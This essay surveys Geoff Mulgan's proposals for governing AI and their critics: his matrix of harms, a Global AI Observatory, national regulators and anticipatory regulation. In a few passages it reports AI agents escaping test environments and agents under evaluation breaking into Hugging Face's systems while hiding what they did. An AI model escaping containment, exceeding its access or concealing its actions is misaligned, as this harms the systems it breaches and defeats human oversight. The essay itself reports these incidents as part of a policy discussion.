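# Geoff Mulgan's essays on the missing institutions for governing AI

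## Mulgan's argument that AI has outrun its governance

Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, argues that governments lack the public bodies they need to govern artificial intelligence (AI). He expects AI, like the car, to do a great deal of both good and harm, and thinks societies shift the balance towards good through regulators, registries, standards and norms. Governments had a decade to create these for AI, which he thinks they wasted.

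Mulgan came to the subject through government. In a 2024 interview with Anja Kaspersen, conducted in English for Carnegie Council's *Cuando la ciencia se encuentra con el poder, con Geoff Mulgan*, he recalled a first job in city government, time at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) among the people then creating the internet, and a long period in the UK government, where he ran the strategy team and policy for the prime minister. He told her that he is in many ways "a boring bureaucrat" who likes making systems and rules. From 2011 to 2019 he was chief executive of Nesta, a British innovation foundation that also funded public-sector AI projects. In early 2024 he co-founded the Institutional Architecture Lab, which works on designing public institutions, and by that spring he was writing about what a new British government might build, in *Designing new public institutions for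 the UK in the 2020s and beyond*.

His main essays on AI governance are these:

- 29 June 2023, in the magazine Noema: an essay by Mulgan and Siddarth, with the fullest statement of the diagnosis. Divya Siddarth is a political economist who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project; the "I" in the text is Mulgan.
- 6 July 2023, for the Carnegie Council, an ethics nonprofit: *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, a proposal for an international body to gather and publish facts about AI.
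- November 2023: Global Brief's *Not so Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*, where Mulgan sets out the "thousand cell matrix".
- 20 August 2026, in the online magazine Arguably: *The AI distraction machine*, on how the industry has avoided regulation. Five days later he put a slightly longer version on his Substack as *The AI distraction playbook*.

Mulgan's diagnosis predates these essays. He says in Global Brief that he first outlined how AI regulators might work in about 2015. In *Governance sinkholes*, a blog post from his years at the foundation Nesta, he argued that new technology regularly creates gaps where a society needs rules and organisations but has none. London's "big stink" of 1858 exposed one such gap, and the city responded with sewers and public health bodies that still exist. He thought the next gap was in data and knowledge, because nobody had both the skill and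 the authority to link health or police records and weigh the benefits against the risks.

### Four groups and no adequate plan

By June 2023, the gap in governance was AI itself. Mulgan and Siddarth sort those trying to steer the debate into four groups. One is the big companies, which promise that agreements among themselves will prevent the worst abuses. They publicly call for regulation while working on proposals that would apply only to the main incumbents. Another is the leading technologists, who, according to the essay, have almost nothing practical to offer. For example, Americans favoured the proposed pause in training large models by roughly five to one, but its backers had few ideas, if any, about how to carry it out.

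Mulgan judges governments somewhat less harshly because they had at least moved past rhetoric. The European Union was writing a law that sorts AI systems by level of risk. China had strict rules on deepfakes and a potentially powerful regulator in its Cyberspace Administration. Britain was hoping its existing regulators could cope. The fourth group, international gatherings and bodies, had produced "vague hand-wringing" and hardly any proposals.

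The essay also attributes the failure to the way most people who comment on AI treat it as an issue of copyright, competition, privacy, policing, economic growth or some other familiar subject, when the technology is too general to fit within any one of them. Mulgan gave a second reason in Global Brief. When governments set out to stop nuclear proliferation or cut ozone-depleting chemicals, scientists and politicians both understood the threat and their own roles in addressing it. With AI, he argued, politicians neglected their role, and the scientists who stepped in were poorly prepared to design governance.

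This charge is too broad if it applies to technologists in general. Only a week after the Noema essay, Mulgan and colleagues pointed readers to an existing attempt to map options for governing more advanced AI, and by November Mulgan was attacking scientists for a specific plan, the licensing of large models. The narrower claim that few of the most outspoken people had worked out which institution would do the work is easier to defend. His remark about Britain also still held more than three years later. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

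### What the missing institutions would do

Mulgan's proposals can be sorted under four headings: monitoring, assessment, licensing and metagovernance. He does not present them as a list himself.

Monitoring means knowing what AI systems are doing in the world, and the concrete task is to build an incident database. Whenever a system causes harm or nearly does, someone files a standard record of its purpose, where it was used, and how its makers trained and tested it. Mulgan and Siddarth cite the trouble over welfare payments in Rotterdam as a case that belongs in the database. The model is aviation. Mulgan told Carnegie Council that flying became much safer because airlines log and share their problems and near misses.

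Ministers can't tell from raw records what to expect, so somebody also has to assess the records. Mulgan and colleagues want an annual report with forecasts and scenarios for the technologies likely to go live in the next two or three years. A working group might, for instance, estimate how language models will affect jobs and skills. The proposed Global AI Observatory would handle both the records and their assessment, and leave decisions to governments.

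Licensing, the power to require official permission, is a job for regulators. Mulgan describes an unusual version of it as part of what he calls anticipatory regulation, which starts while a technology is still developing. A regulator would let a company offer a new service on stated conditions, then track data on what happens and review the permission after a year.

Metagovernance is the oversight of all these bodies as a set. In the 2023 observatory texts, the word appears only in the name of a co-author's organisation, the Metagovernance Project, but the authors share the underlying concern. They say the greatest risk is a scatter of unconnected efforts, none with enough traction. A first task would be to map who covers what and where the gaps are. Others have begun this work, and the think tank Brookings reported on some of the results in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance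 landscape* (2026).

### The thousand-cell matrix

Mulgan's best-known image shows what such a chart would look like. In the Noema essay, he presents a table with three columns of eight entries each and asks the reader to treat the columns as the axes of a cube. The first axis is the harm: misinformation, bias, disruption, disaster, economic impoverishment, monopoly, abuse or distrust. The second is the field in which it occurs: media, politics, health, war, finance, trade, education or policing. The third is the possible response: legal liability, transparency, safety standards, bans, supervised trials, licensing, voluntary codes or public education.

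Eight times eight times eight makes 512 cells, or "many hundreds of cells" in the essay's phrase. Mulgan leaves them blank. Three of them might read like this:

| Harm | Field | Response | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Policing | Transparency | A police force that scores suspects by algorithm publishes where the data came from and gives reasons for each score |
| Misinformation | Politics | Ban | Nobody may circulate a faked video of a candidate during a campaign |
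| Economic impoverishment | Finance | Legal liability | A lender pays compensation when its model wrongly turns down a loan |

By November 2023 the cube had grown to a thousand cells, which would take ten entries on each axis. Mulgan did not publish longer lists, so the figure is best read as a round number meaning "a lot". The number of cells also doesn't predict how many laws AI will need. One axis consists of responses, so the published lists give 64 problems (each a harm in a field) and eight tools to try on each. Some combinations, such as monopoly in policing, may hardly matter, and one rule can cover many cells. A general law on liability for AI, for example, would apply to all 64 problems.

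Still, the picture achieves its main purpose of making any single remedy look small. Attempts to catalogue the remedies have also produced very long lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database contains more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks. It sorts each one by its aim and the instrument it uses, and then by the risk, who should act, the stage in a system's life and the stage of risk management. These are recommendations, so a count of rules in force would be different.

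Mulgan's favourite argument for the matrix is a comparison with the car. Governments responded to cars with speed limits, road markings, driving tests, seatbelts, drink-drive laws and emissions standards. Speed bumps came later, often out of concern for children, followed by a push to stop drivers idling their engines outside schools. Some of these measures are laws and others are only norms, and many different institutions look after them. Mulgan told Carnegie Council that no single notion of safety settled what to do about the car, and that none will for AI. He made the comparison again in August 2026 in *Robots are questions as well as answers* (Mulgan, 2026), writing that AI and robots would be no different.

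His other comparison is with finance. In Global Brief he points out that governments regulate finance through separate, complicated rules for pensions, shares, insurance, savings, mortgages and crypto, rather than through generic principles.

Mulgan's comparisons with cars and finance also support a point he doesn't draw from them, that governments regulate the thing itself as well as its uses. Emissions standards and safety tests apply to a vehicle whoever drives it and wherever it goes. Finance has general rules too, such as the minimum capital a bank must hold whatever it sells. Governments also had most of a century to learn from car accidents. Mulgan doesn't expect them to have that long with AI, so he wants regulators with broad powers and room for judgement, because a legislature that tried to cover each case with its own statute would never keep up.

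### His position on licensing

Mulgan's objection to licensing is narrower than his tone suggests. The Noema table lists licensing as one of eight responses, with "foundational models" as the example. (These are usually called foundation models, large general-purpose models on which companies build many products.) In Global Brief he complains that most of the debate treats generic solutions, such as licences for these models, as sufficient. He writes that many scientists talk as if generic licensing or safety rules would be enough, and that "This is quite wrong." Two months later he recommended "temporary, contingent licenses" to Kaspersen.

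Mulgan accepts licensing as a tool but denies that a general licence for foundation models would be enough on its own, and he prefers licences with conditions and a review date. The 2023 essays leave open whether a developer should need permission before training or releasing a foundation model.

The sort of scheme Mulgan was criticising has been proposed. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, takes up the suggestion of a comprehensive national regime to track and license the creation and spread of frontier models (the most capable ones) and critical hardware. But Mulgan names no scientist who thinks such a regime would be enough, and some who want rules for frontier models explicitly say it would not be. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that a narrow AI safety bill would be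 only an initial part of the action Britain needs, and that ministers should present it that way.

### Dangers that come before any use

A harder problem for the matrix is that it sorts dangers by field of use, and some dangers may arise before a model has a use. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in late 2026 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, opens with recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. An agent that escapes a laboratory's test system is not yet working in health, finance or war, so it fits nowhere in the matrix. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is a similar case, since it has that ability whichever product it ends up in. And if the developer lets anyone download the model, no regulator of hospitals or banks can recall it. The obvious remedy for such dangers is to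 test the model before release, whatever its intended use, and withhold it if it fails.

One reply, from *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026), is that risk is not an objective property of "the model itself", because people choose what to name, measure and address. Domino and Weedon also argue that a technical framing gives questions of rights and remedy lower priority. This is a good argument about priorities, and Mulgan would agree with most of it, but the agent still escaped, however anyone describes the risk. Governments also act on models as such. Domino and Weedon recount that after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a US export control directive led the company to suspend access.

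Mulgan's texts give some attention to longer-term risks. He grants that these are important, though he thinks people have often played them up to keep governments from acting in the present. His first example for the incident database is AI that helps create dangerous pathogens, and the registry of important systems would ideally come with rules giving outsiders access to models for scrutiny. In 2026 he called the testing of foundation models by Britain's AI Security Institute "important work", and he saw a good case for having the big companies check each other's models, so long as there is a public backstop. These positions are compatible with the matrix. A rule on police algorithms fills one cell, while a test for catastrophic abilities before release fills a row, because it addresses one harm, disaster, across all eight fields.

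His reason for ranking such tests low is weaker. He writes that they address "only a tiny fraction of the risks". That is true by a count of the matrix's cells, but the cells aren't weighted, and a single one marked disaster could matter more than several hundred others. Unlike the MIT database, the matrix also has no axis for the stage in a system's life at which someone should step in, which is the point in dispute. An incident database can't make up for that, because it records a danger only after something has gone wrong. For the escaped agent, then, Mulgan can offer scrutiny of the model and a public backstop behind the companies' own tests. He has not said what result should stop a release, or which body would have the power to stop it.

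## The proposal for a Global AI Observatory

The Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would gather facts for governments but have no power to stop an AI release. Mulgan and his co-authors argued that governments can't sensibly regulate what they don't understand, and wrote in 2023 that much about AI was opaque, often deliberately.

Mulgan had five co-authors: Saffron Huang and Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project; Thomas Malone, who directs MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence; Joshua Tan, who runs the Metagovernance Project; and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The Noema essay and the Carnegie Council proposal give the observatory six functions. In a shorter version for MIT's business school, *The world needs a global AI observatory*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues list four.

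### The six functions

1. The incident database, with its standard records of harms and near misses, would help governments coordinate across borders. The authors hope it would also make misunderstandings less likely in an AI arms race. They don't say who would have to file a report.
2. A registry would list the AI systems that matter most, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. Its purpose is to track the consequences of those systems. The entries would presumably come from the organisations that build and run them. Singapore already had a registry of its own in 2023, Mulgan and colleagues noted, and Britain was considering one.
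3. A shared body of data would cover spending on AI, where it goes and what people use AI for. Many organisations already published such figures, though investment remained hard to see into. GAIO would put them in one place where officials could easily find them.
4. Working groups would study the effects of AI on labour markets, education, media and healthcare, using data and expertise from around the world, and forecast what was coming. They would measure benefits as well as harms, from the economic value of AI products to the effects of AI-driven social media on mental health and political polarisation.
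5. The observatory could offer governments policy options and model laws to adapt, and possibly help them legislate. The authors cite two precedents, Co-Develop, which promotes digital public infrastructure, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
6. The annual report would set out the main issues and the choices before governments, alongside its forecasts. It could build on the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of AI statistics.

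### One case, from report to advice

Mulgan and Siddarth give only part of a sentence to the Rotterdam welfare case, in which the city used an algorithm to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Under the proposal, the case might have gone as follows.

First, the city, the firm that built the system, a caseworker or a journalist has to report the problem. GAIO's staff then turn the report into a standard record. If the record shows that people who spoke poor Dutch got higher risk scores, another city could find that out before buying a similar tool.

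The registry might miss the system. A single city's welfare algorithm ranks low on the number of people affected and the hours they spend with it, but high on the stakes, since a family can lose its income. The authors don't say how they would weigh these three criteria. Welfare isn't among their four examples of subjects for working groups, so GAIO would need to add a group that could collect similar cases and estimate how often such models flag the wrong people for investigation. The observatory could then offer governments options such as a ban on using language skills as an input, a test for bias before use, or a right to an explanation. Its annual report might describe the pattern across countries. The Dutch parliament would decide whether to act on the advice.

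All of this depends on someone first reporting the case, and the people who know most about it usually have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

### The climate panel as a model

The model for the Global AI Observatory is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research that others have published and leaves policy to governments. Countries that disagree about what to do can still argue from the same evidence.

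GAIO would have to work much faster than the IPCC. Each cycle of IPCC reports takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A cycle that began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would end in 2028 or 2029. Mulgan and colleagues want GAIO to assess new developments quickly.

They also want to draw on thousands of scientists and citizens, which they consider essential for spotting new abilities in AI systems. This is plausible, since a committee can't try everything that millions of users try. But open submissions attract mistakes, hoaxes and campaigns, and the proposal doesn't explain how the staff would screen them out.

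The third departure is whistleblowing. The proposal cites the generous rewards the US government pays to people who report wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. GAIO would collect no fines, so it would need another source of money for rewards, and the proposal doesn't identify a funder even for the observatory itself. GAIO also couldn't protect an engineer whose employer sued her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, because only national law can do that.

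The observatory's members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities. They would nominate the contributors, as at the IPCC, considering expertise, a mix of disciplines and a spread of countries, with as much openness as possible about conflicts of interest. GAIO would also have formal links to bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Mulgan and Siddarth expect some of its legitimacy to come from government support and some from scientists, but much from the quality of its work. They admit that winning over the United States, China, Britain, the EU and India won't be easy.

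The IPCC has another source of legitimacy that GAIO would struggle to copy. Governments help define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, so they can't easily disown the result. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that these layers of review are also why the reports take years. A body that publishes within weeks can't wait for every government to approve the wording, so it would have to earn trust through years of being right.

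### Facts, rules and company secrets

GAIO is meant to leave prescription to governments, but in the six-function versions its registry would ideally come with rules on outside access to models, which are a form of prescription. GAIO could avoid this conflict by publishing a recommended standard for governments to enact, but the authors don't describe the rules that way.

Model laws raise a milder form of the same problem. The IPCC also compares policy options, but it doesn't draft statutes. The IAEA helps countries write nuclear laws, but it also has inspectors and binding agreements. The MIT version of the proposal leaves out both the access rules and the model laws, without explanation. This version fits the facts-only principle best, but it is also the least likely to give anyone access to a company's systems.

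Even the facts can be contentious. The closest existing body to GAIO is a UN panel of scientists, and Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to its definition of AI. He argues that it obscures the people who design AI systems more than earlier OECD and EU definitions did, so a document that tries to be neutral ends up political. He grants that the same report blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, which weakens his objection. Still, a GAIO official writing up Rotterdam would have to choose between "the model was biased" and "the city chose to profile poor people", which describe the same event but point to different remedies.

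Company secrecy is a bigger problem for the comparison with climate science. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's help, but outsiders need OpenAI's help to learn how it trained a model, how people use that model or how often it goes wrong. Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception because anyone can test them, though testing doesn't show how people use them.

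The UN panel has already run into this problem. To describe recent developments, the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites companies' own documents, including Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview and a blog post by Google's chief executive. The panel also judges that the institutions needed for independent assessment of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic".

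The IPCC is therefore a good model for the working groups and the annual report, which would digest published research, but a poor one for the database and the registry. Aviation is a better model for those, but governments require airlines to report accidents. GAIO could count on similar reports from AI companies only if its member states made them compulsory. Mulgan and colleagues present the observatory as a necessary condition for more serious regulation, but some regulation would have to come first for the observatory to collect incident data reliably.

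### Who took it up

The fullest endorsement came later in 2023 from Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. "Soft law" is their term for norms, standards and guidelines that aren't legally binding. Only one of the five components in their scheme, a body with limited enforcement powers, would need a treaty. They call GAIO the most important of the other four. They would prefer it to rest on a treaty, or at least a resolution, but think it could start without either.

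Wallach and colleagues repeat the six functions almost unchanged, but their GAIO would also get existing institutions to cooperate and would itself take on the tasks that none of them performs. They propose four registries, covering incidents (including ones that never became public), upcoming applications, each system's history of testing and use, and where data, code and models came from. The record of testing and use would help countries that can't afford to evaluate a system themselves. They concede that somebody must still work out GAIO's structure and a plan for creating it.

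This support comes from sources connected to the proposal. Carnegie Council published the GAIO proposal, and Wallach and Kaspersen were both senior fellows there. A less closely connected source is Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research and referred to GAIO in his 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*. The UN panel isn't evidence of Mulgan's influence. The resolution that created it doesn't mention GAIO, and Mulgan and Siddarth themselves say people had been discussing an IPCC for AI for several years.

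### The case for using what exists

Mulgan worries about unconnected efforts, but a new observatory might become another one. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Global AI governance*. They call the present set of international bodies a weak "regime complex", meaning that the bodies overlap but mostly work separately, and they say new institutions risk spreading authority more thinly. An IPCC for AI would also lack the decades of international cooperation among experts that the climate panel grew out of. Roberts, Hine and colleagues would rather have existing bodies share information, align their targets and form partnerships.

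But Roberts and colleagues also say that the highest priority is to align these bodies around common goals developed by an expert body, and they credit the IPCC with informing climate action by many separate actors. They would like the UN to fill this role for AI, but doubt that it can, and suggest the OECD as a stopgap. Some states might ignore the OECD because its members are mostly European, so they propose that the G20 commission specific projects from it. They disagree with Mulgan mostly about who should do the work. They were too pessimistic about the UN, since the General Assembly created its panel the following year.

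In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make a more positive case for leaving governance spread out. They argue that many overlapping bodies can try different approaches and that if one stalls, the others can carry on, whereas a central structure would be slow and vulnerable to geopolitics. They mainly oppose a global regulator modelled on the IAEA, and an observatory without powers could be part of their network.

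Kerry and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt, the Global Partnership on AI. It began as a Canadian and French plan for a panel like the IPCC, launched in 2020 with 15 members, and joined forces with the OECD in 2024. They present this as an example of networks growing together, but it also shows how hard it is to keep an IPCC for AI going as a separate body.

Overlap is useful for some of GAIO's functions and harmful for others. Two independent assessments of AI's effect on jobs are better than one because readers can compare them. But if two incident databases use different definitions, their counts can't be added together. The argument for networks is therefore a strong objection to a single annual report but a weak one to a common format for incidents.

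### The six functions in late 2026

Of the observatory's proposed functions, other bodies now come closest to performing the annual report and the studies of impact. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the new panel 40 members, who serve for three years, and calls for a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel's first report covers all four subjects that Mulgan wanted working groups to study. A second assessment, the International AI Safety Report, concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it and also co-chairs the UN panel.

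The UN panel can also work fast. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a brief on the breach, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Mulgan and colleagues asked for quick assessments like this one, although the Council on Foreign Relations points out that such briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

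The panel has some of the weaknesses that GAIO would have had. It can only synthesise existing research, and it can't compel companies to hand anything over. Its remit excludes military AI, so it can't cover war, one of the fields in Mulgan's matrix. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but four of the 40 have their main jobs at big US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ahmed (2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assessed, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Such links don't prove that anyone bent a finding, but they hurt a body that depends on trust. The United States has also objected to the panel, though two of its members are American, the most the rules allow for any country. The Inquirer quoted a US official as saying, "We will not cede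 authority over AI to international bodies." The official qualified this by saying that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies.

Shared data on AI is fairly good. Stanford published a new AI Index in 2026, and the OECD's policy observatory tracks what governments are doing. But reliable figures on how people use AI still come mostly from AI companies.

Policy advice is patchier. The panel plans a brief on which governance instruments work, but its reports must be non-prescriptive, which rules out much of what Mulgan meant by model laws. UNESCO helps countries apply its AI recommendation, but Roberts and colleagues found that, more than a year after its adoption, fewer than a quarter of the signatories had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools.

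There are now several partial systems for incidents. The OECD's monitor collects cases from news reports, so it misses those that journalists miss. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but the reports go to European authorities. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel between them for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they also agreed to regular talks. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, the two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, and meant it for serious incidents involving each country's most advanced models. The channel could serve one purpose of Mulgan's database, which is to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between rivals. It would do nothing for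 Rotterdam, and because its alerts would pass privately between two governments, they would not add to a record that others can study.

None of these bodies keeps a worldwide registry of important AI systems, sets rules for access to models or pays whistleblowers. The EU's law provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but only for Europe. A city outside Europe that now bought a welfare algorithm like Rotterdam's wouldn't have to report it to any international body.

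## The call for national AI regulators

An observatory can advise, but only a government can order a company to open its records or withdraw a product, so in a November 2023 Global Brief essay Mulgan also called for "a new family of regulators" at the national level, often working with existing ones. He said he had outlined them eight years earlier and had not expected governments to take so long. He also wanted much better training for politicians, who in his view hold serious power with no preparation for the science they must deal with.

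### The Machine Intelligence Commission

Mulgan had outlined the idea earlier, in a February 2016 talk at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In the resulting paper, *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, he proposed a public institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of algorithms, machine learning tools and uses of big data.

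Mulgan argued that the public would trust these technologies only if an institution of this kind was checking them, and that without trust Britain would also lose much of the economic benefit. One of his models was the regulation of human fertilisation, where a British public authority has licensed clinics and embryo research since 1991. He cited genetically modified crops and personal health data as warnings, because distrust had held back progress in both.

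Nesta later described the commission as guiding "behaviours, understanding, norms and rules", with some formal powers of investigation and action. It sounds weaker than the fertility authority because the description doesn't mention licences. If a lender's model repeatedly rejected applicants from one district, the commission might have examined the model, published its findings and pressed the lender or the financial regulator to act.

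Nesta then said that the government was implementing the proposal as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which opened in 2018. That description was generous, because the centre took up the commission's subject without its proposed powers. It sat inside government and considered dilemmas such as facial recognition and targeted advertising, but it had no legal power to inspect a company. Mulgan wrote in 2024 that it "never won political engagement".

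### Anticipatory regulation, applied to a driverless taxi

The commission was part of a wider idea about how regulators should work. In *Anticipatory regulation*, Mulgan (2017) writes that the dominant theory since the 1970s had been that regulators should set simple, stable rules and then stand back. They could ignore a new product until it reached a certain size. He thought this still worked fairly well for stable industries, but digital firms can become huge before a regulator has looked at them. He wanted regulators to get involved earlier and keep changing the rules as they learned.

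Driverless taxis are a good example, because Singapore has done some of this with real cars. Officials first scan for emerging technologies and ask what would change if they spread, such as who pays after a crash when nobody was driving. They can also write scenarios, imagined futures used to test whether a rule would still work. The US road safety agency had policies on autonomous vehicles in 2013, well before such cars were common.

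The next step is a trial in a limited setting, which regulators often call a sandbox or a testbed. Singapore's transport authority relaxed its laws to let companies test cars on public roads. According to Nesta's *A working model for anticipatory regulation*, a committee with public and private members oversaw the work, and a research centre tested the technology in the laboratory and on the road.

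The regulator uses the results to adjust the rules. Mulgan wrote that regulation should often be "iterative rather than definitive", starting with guidelines and becoming more detailed as evidence comes in. If the taxis braked badly in heavy rain, for instance, the regulator could keep them off the road in storms and lift the ban once the company had fixed the fault.

All of this has to work across sectors, since a driverless taxi concerns the police, the city, insurers and data protection regulators. Writing about drones, Mulgan expected that one agency would probably lead for a fixed period. Regulators can also borrow expertise. Nesta's *Renewing Regulation* recounts that when Toyota cars were accelerating without warning, the US road safety agency couldn't test the software properly and called in NASA.

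Nesta distinguishes three modes of regulation by how far they go beyond existing law. In the advisory mode, a company developing a driverless taxi changes the taxi to fit the rules. In the adaptive mode, the government may change the rules as well, perhaps by dropping a requirement for someone at the wheel. In the fully anticipatory mode, regulators, companies, cities and the public work out what they want from the technology over the next 10 to 20 years, possibly before it is ready to use. Nesta found little evidence that any regulator was working in all three modes.

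The best results come from finance. By 2019, 89 firms had used the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, and 90 percent of the first group had brought products to market. The authority's own assessment found that the sandbox made it quicker and cheaper to launch a product. But these findings don't show whether customers suffered less harm. Nesta acknowledged little robust evidence about which regulatory practices work, and wanted at least a tenth of any government fund for such experiments to go to evaluation.

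The taxi is also an easy case because a regulator can confine it to a few streets, whereas a company can offer a chatbot to most of the world on the day it is ready. A trial might limit the number of users or the permitted uses, but only if the company agrees to wait or the law requires it to. The friendly advice that worked in finance won't be enough for products like these, so anticipatory regulation needs some form of licensing.

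### Designing the new body

In his 2024 paper on British institutions, Mulgan lists AI among more than a dozen fields that may need new bodies. He includes it because questions such as liability and facial recognition cut across the remits of existing regulators. He expects a lattice of institutions, like the one that governs cars, rather than one AI ministry. He also describes an "iron law of incumbent scepticism", which says that the heads of existing bodies always think new tasks should go to existing bodies, though he admits they are sometimes right.

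Mulgan's former colleagues at Nesta questioned in a working paper whether new cross-sector bodies would solve the problem or only add to the complexity. Their 2019 report put more weight on changing how regulators work than on creating more of them.

For anyone who does want a new body, Mulgan (2024), in *Designing New Institutions*, sets out twelve matters to settle before turning to its legal form, funding and recruitment. He doesn't work through them for an AI regulator, but several are easy to apply:

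- Its "metabolism" is what keeps it alive: power, money and the ability to attract support. A levy on AI companies would give the regulator a steady income but make it depend on the industry it polices.
- Its accountability can be "hot", meaning constant and highly charged, or "cool", meaning periodic. A regulator that had to satisfy ministers every week would find it hard to hold back a popular product.
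- Its emergency rules determine who can act when normal procedures are too slow, for example by ordering a dangerous model offline over a weekend.

Mulgan also advises against too rigid a mandate, since the task will change. The Institutional Architecture Lab's *A Guide to Designing New Institutions* divides the work into preparation, design, "socialisation" (winning support and legitimacy) and implementation, and names AI among the fields it is meant for. *Designing New Institutions and Renewing Existing Ones*, a United Nations Development Programme playbook that the lab also lists among its publications, gives unemployment caused by AI as one reason to build institutions. Both guides offer a method for designing public bodies of any kind. In January 2024 Mulgan complained that AI had "remarkably few serious designs or options", and the guides don't fill that gap until somebody uses them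 to draft a regulator with a budget, staff and legal powers.

That costs money, and in September 2026 Mulgan and Juha Leppänen, another co-founder of the lab, asked foundations to step in. They wrote in *The trouble with our institutions* (2026), published by Philea, an association of European philanthropies, that political parties are ill-suited to designing institutions and that business will always put its own interests first. They said philanthropy had once paid for social innovations that governments wouldn't support, but that foundations and charities were now "appalled bystanders". Mulgan and Leppänen have an interest here, because their lab does this kind of work with foundations, but they are right that companies have far more money to spend on shaping AI policy than anyone has for designing a regulator.

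Training for politicians is the least developed of Mulgan's proposals. He argues that ministers who don't understand science are easy to manipulate and promise to "follow the science" without knowing what that means. In 2024 he named China and the United States as countries that give politicians extensive support with skills, and said Britain had almost none. But China regulates AI closely and the United States has no national AI regulator, so training evidently doesn't determine whether a country will create one. Training might help ministers question what companies tell them, as long as those companies don't provide it.

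### The case against regulating early

The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that Milton Mueller helped to found, rejects the idea that regulators can foresee and prevent the problems of a complex technology. In a March 2025 commentary, it criticised a draft report for California's governor, which had warned that waiting for stronger evidence of AI's risks could leave society unprepared. The project argued that nobody knows how a transformative technology will affect society until people start using it, and that choices made in ignorance limit what better-informed people can do later. It estimated that useful foresight extends no more than three or four years.

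The California draft had cited a missed opportunity to secure the internet in about 1975. The project pointed out that this was six years before anyone had defined the Internet protocol, and that regulators would have been wrong about most of the problems to come. It also thought early controls would have served those with the most to lose, letting telephone companies protect their revenues and authoritarian governments keep out unwelcome information. Governments did back an official networking standard, OSI, but it failed to catch on while the internet's engineers wrote code that worked.

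This is a strong objection to a shared vision for the next 10 to 20 years. It is weaker against Mulgan's own proposals, because he wants forecasts that look only two or three years ahead and licences that are reviewed after one year. The project even shares the main idea behind his matrix, holding that rules must fit the application, such as flight control, and that generic rules for all AI will be ineffective.

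Its advice to respond to problems as they arise has drawbacks too. Nesta argues that with the 2008 financial crisis and social media, the harm was already severe by the time it was obvious. The project's view of current risks has also held up poorly. In 2025 it saw no evidence that frontier models had transformed cyberattacks, and the following year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A more recent critic, the chartered engineer who writes as prof serious (2026), is closer to Mulgan. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* accepts regulation in principle but opposes rules based on speculative harms. Such rules can block the experiments that would show whether the danger is real, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify them. They can shape how engineers build a technology, and systems designed around a rule are harder to rebuild than the rule is to repeal. Such rules may also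 protect the companies already in the market.

The alternative in that essay is an observatory with access to data and to reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to bodies that can quickly restrict a use or require changes to a system. Mulgan has asked for nearly all of this. Both writers also think speculation about distant dangers draws attention away from present ones. But Mulgan's regulator could set conditions before a company launches a service, while prof serious would generally wait for evidence of harm, including evidence from testing before anyone gets hurt.

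This disagreement is smaller in practice than it looks, because reacting quickly requires a regulator that already exists. The regulator needs staff, access to data and legal powers before the emergency, even if it has written hardly any rules. The objections to early regulation are mostly objections to early rules, and they do little to weaken the case for setting up an institution early. The disagreement remains for irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous model for anyone to download. A quick reaction can't undo it, so the choice is between requiring permission beforehand and accepting the risk.

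### Regulators in the EU, China and Britain

In August 2026 Mulgan wrote that Spain's AI supervision agency was still the only body in the EU that regulated AI. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the European AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose models across the EU. The AI Act gave the Commission the power to fine the makers of those models from 2 August 2026, less than three weeks before Mulgan's essay appeared.

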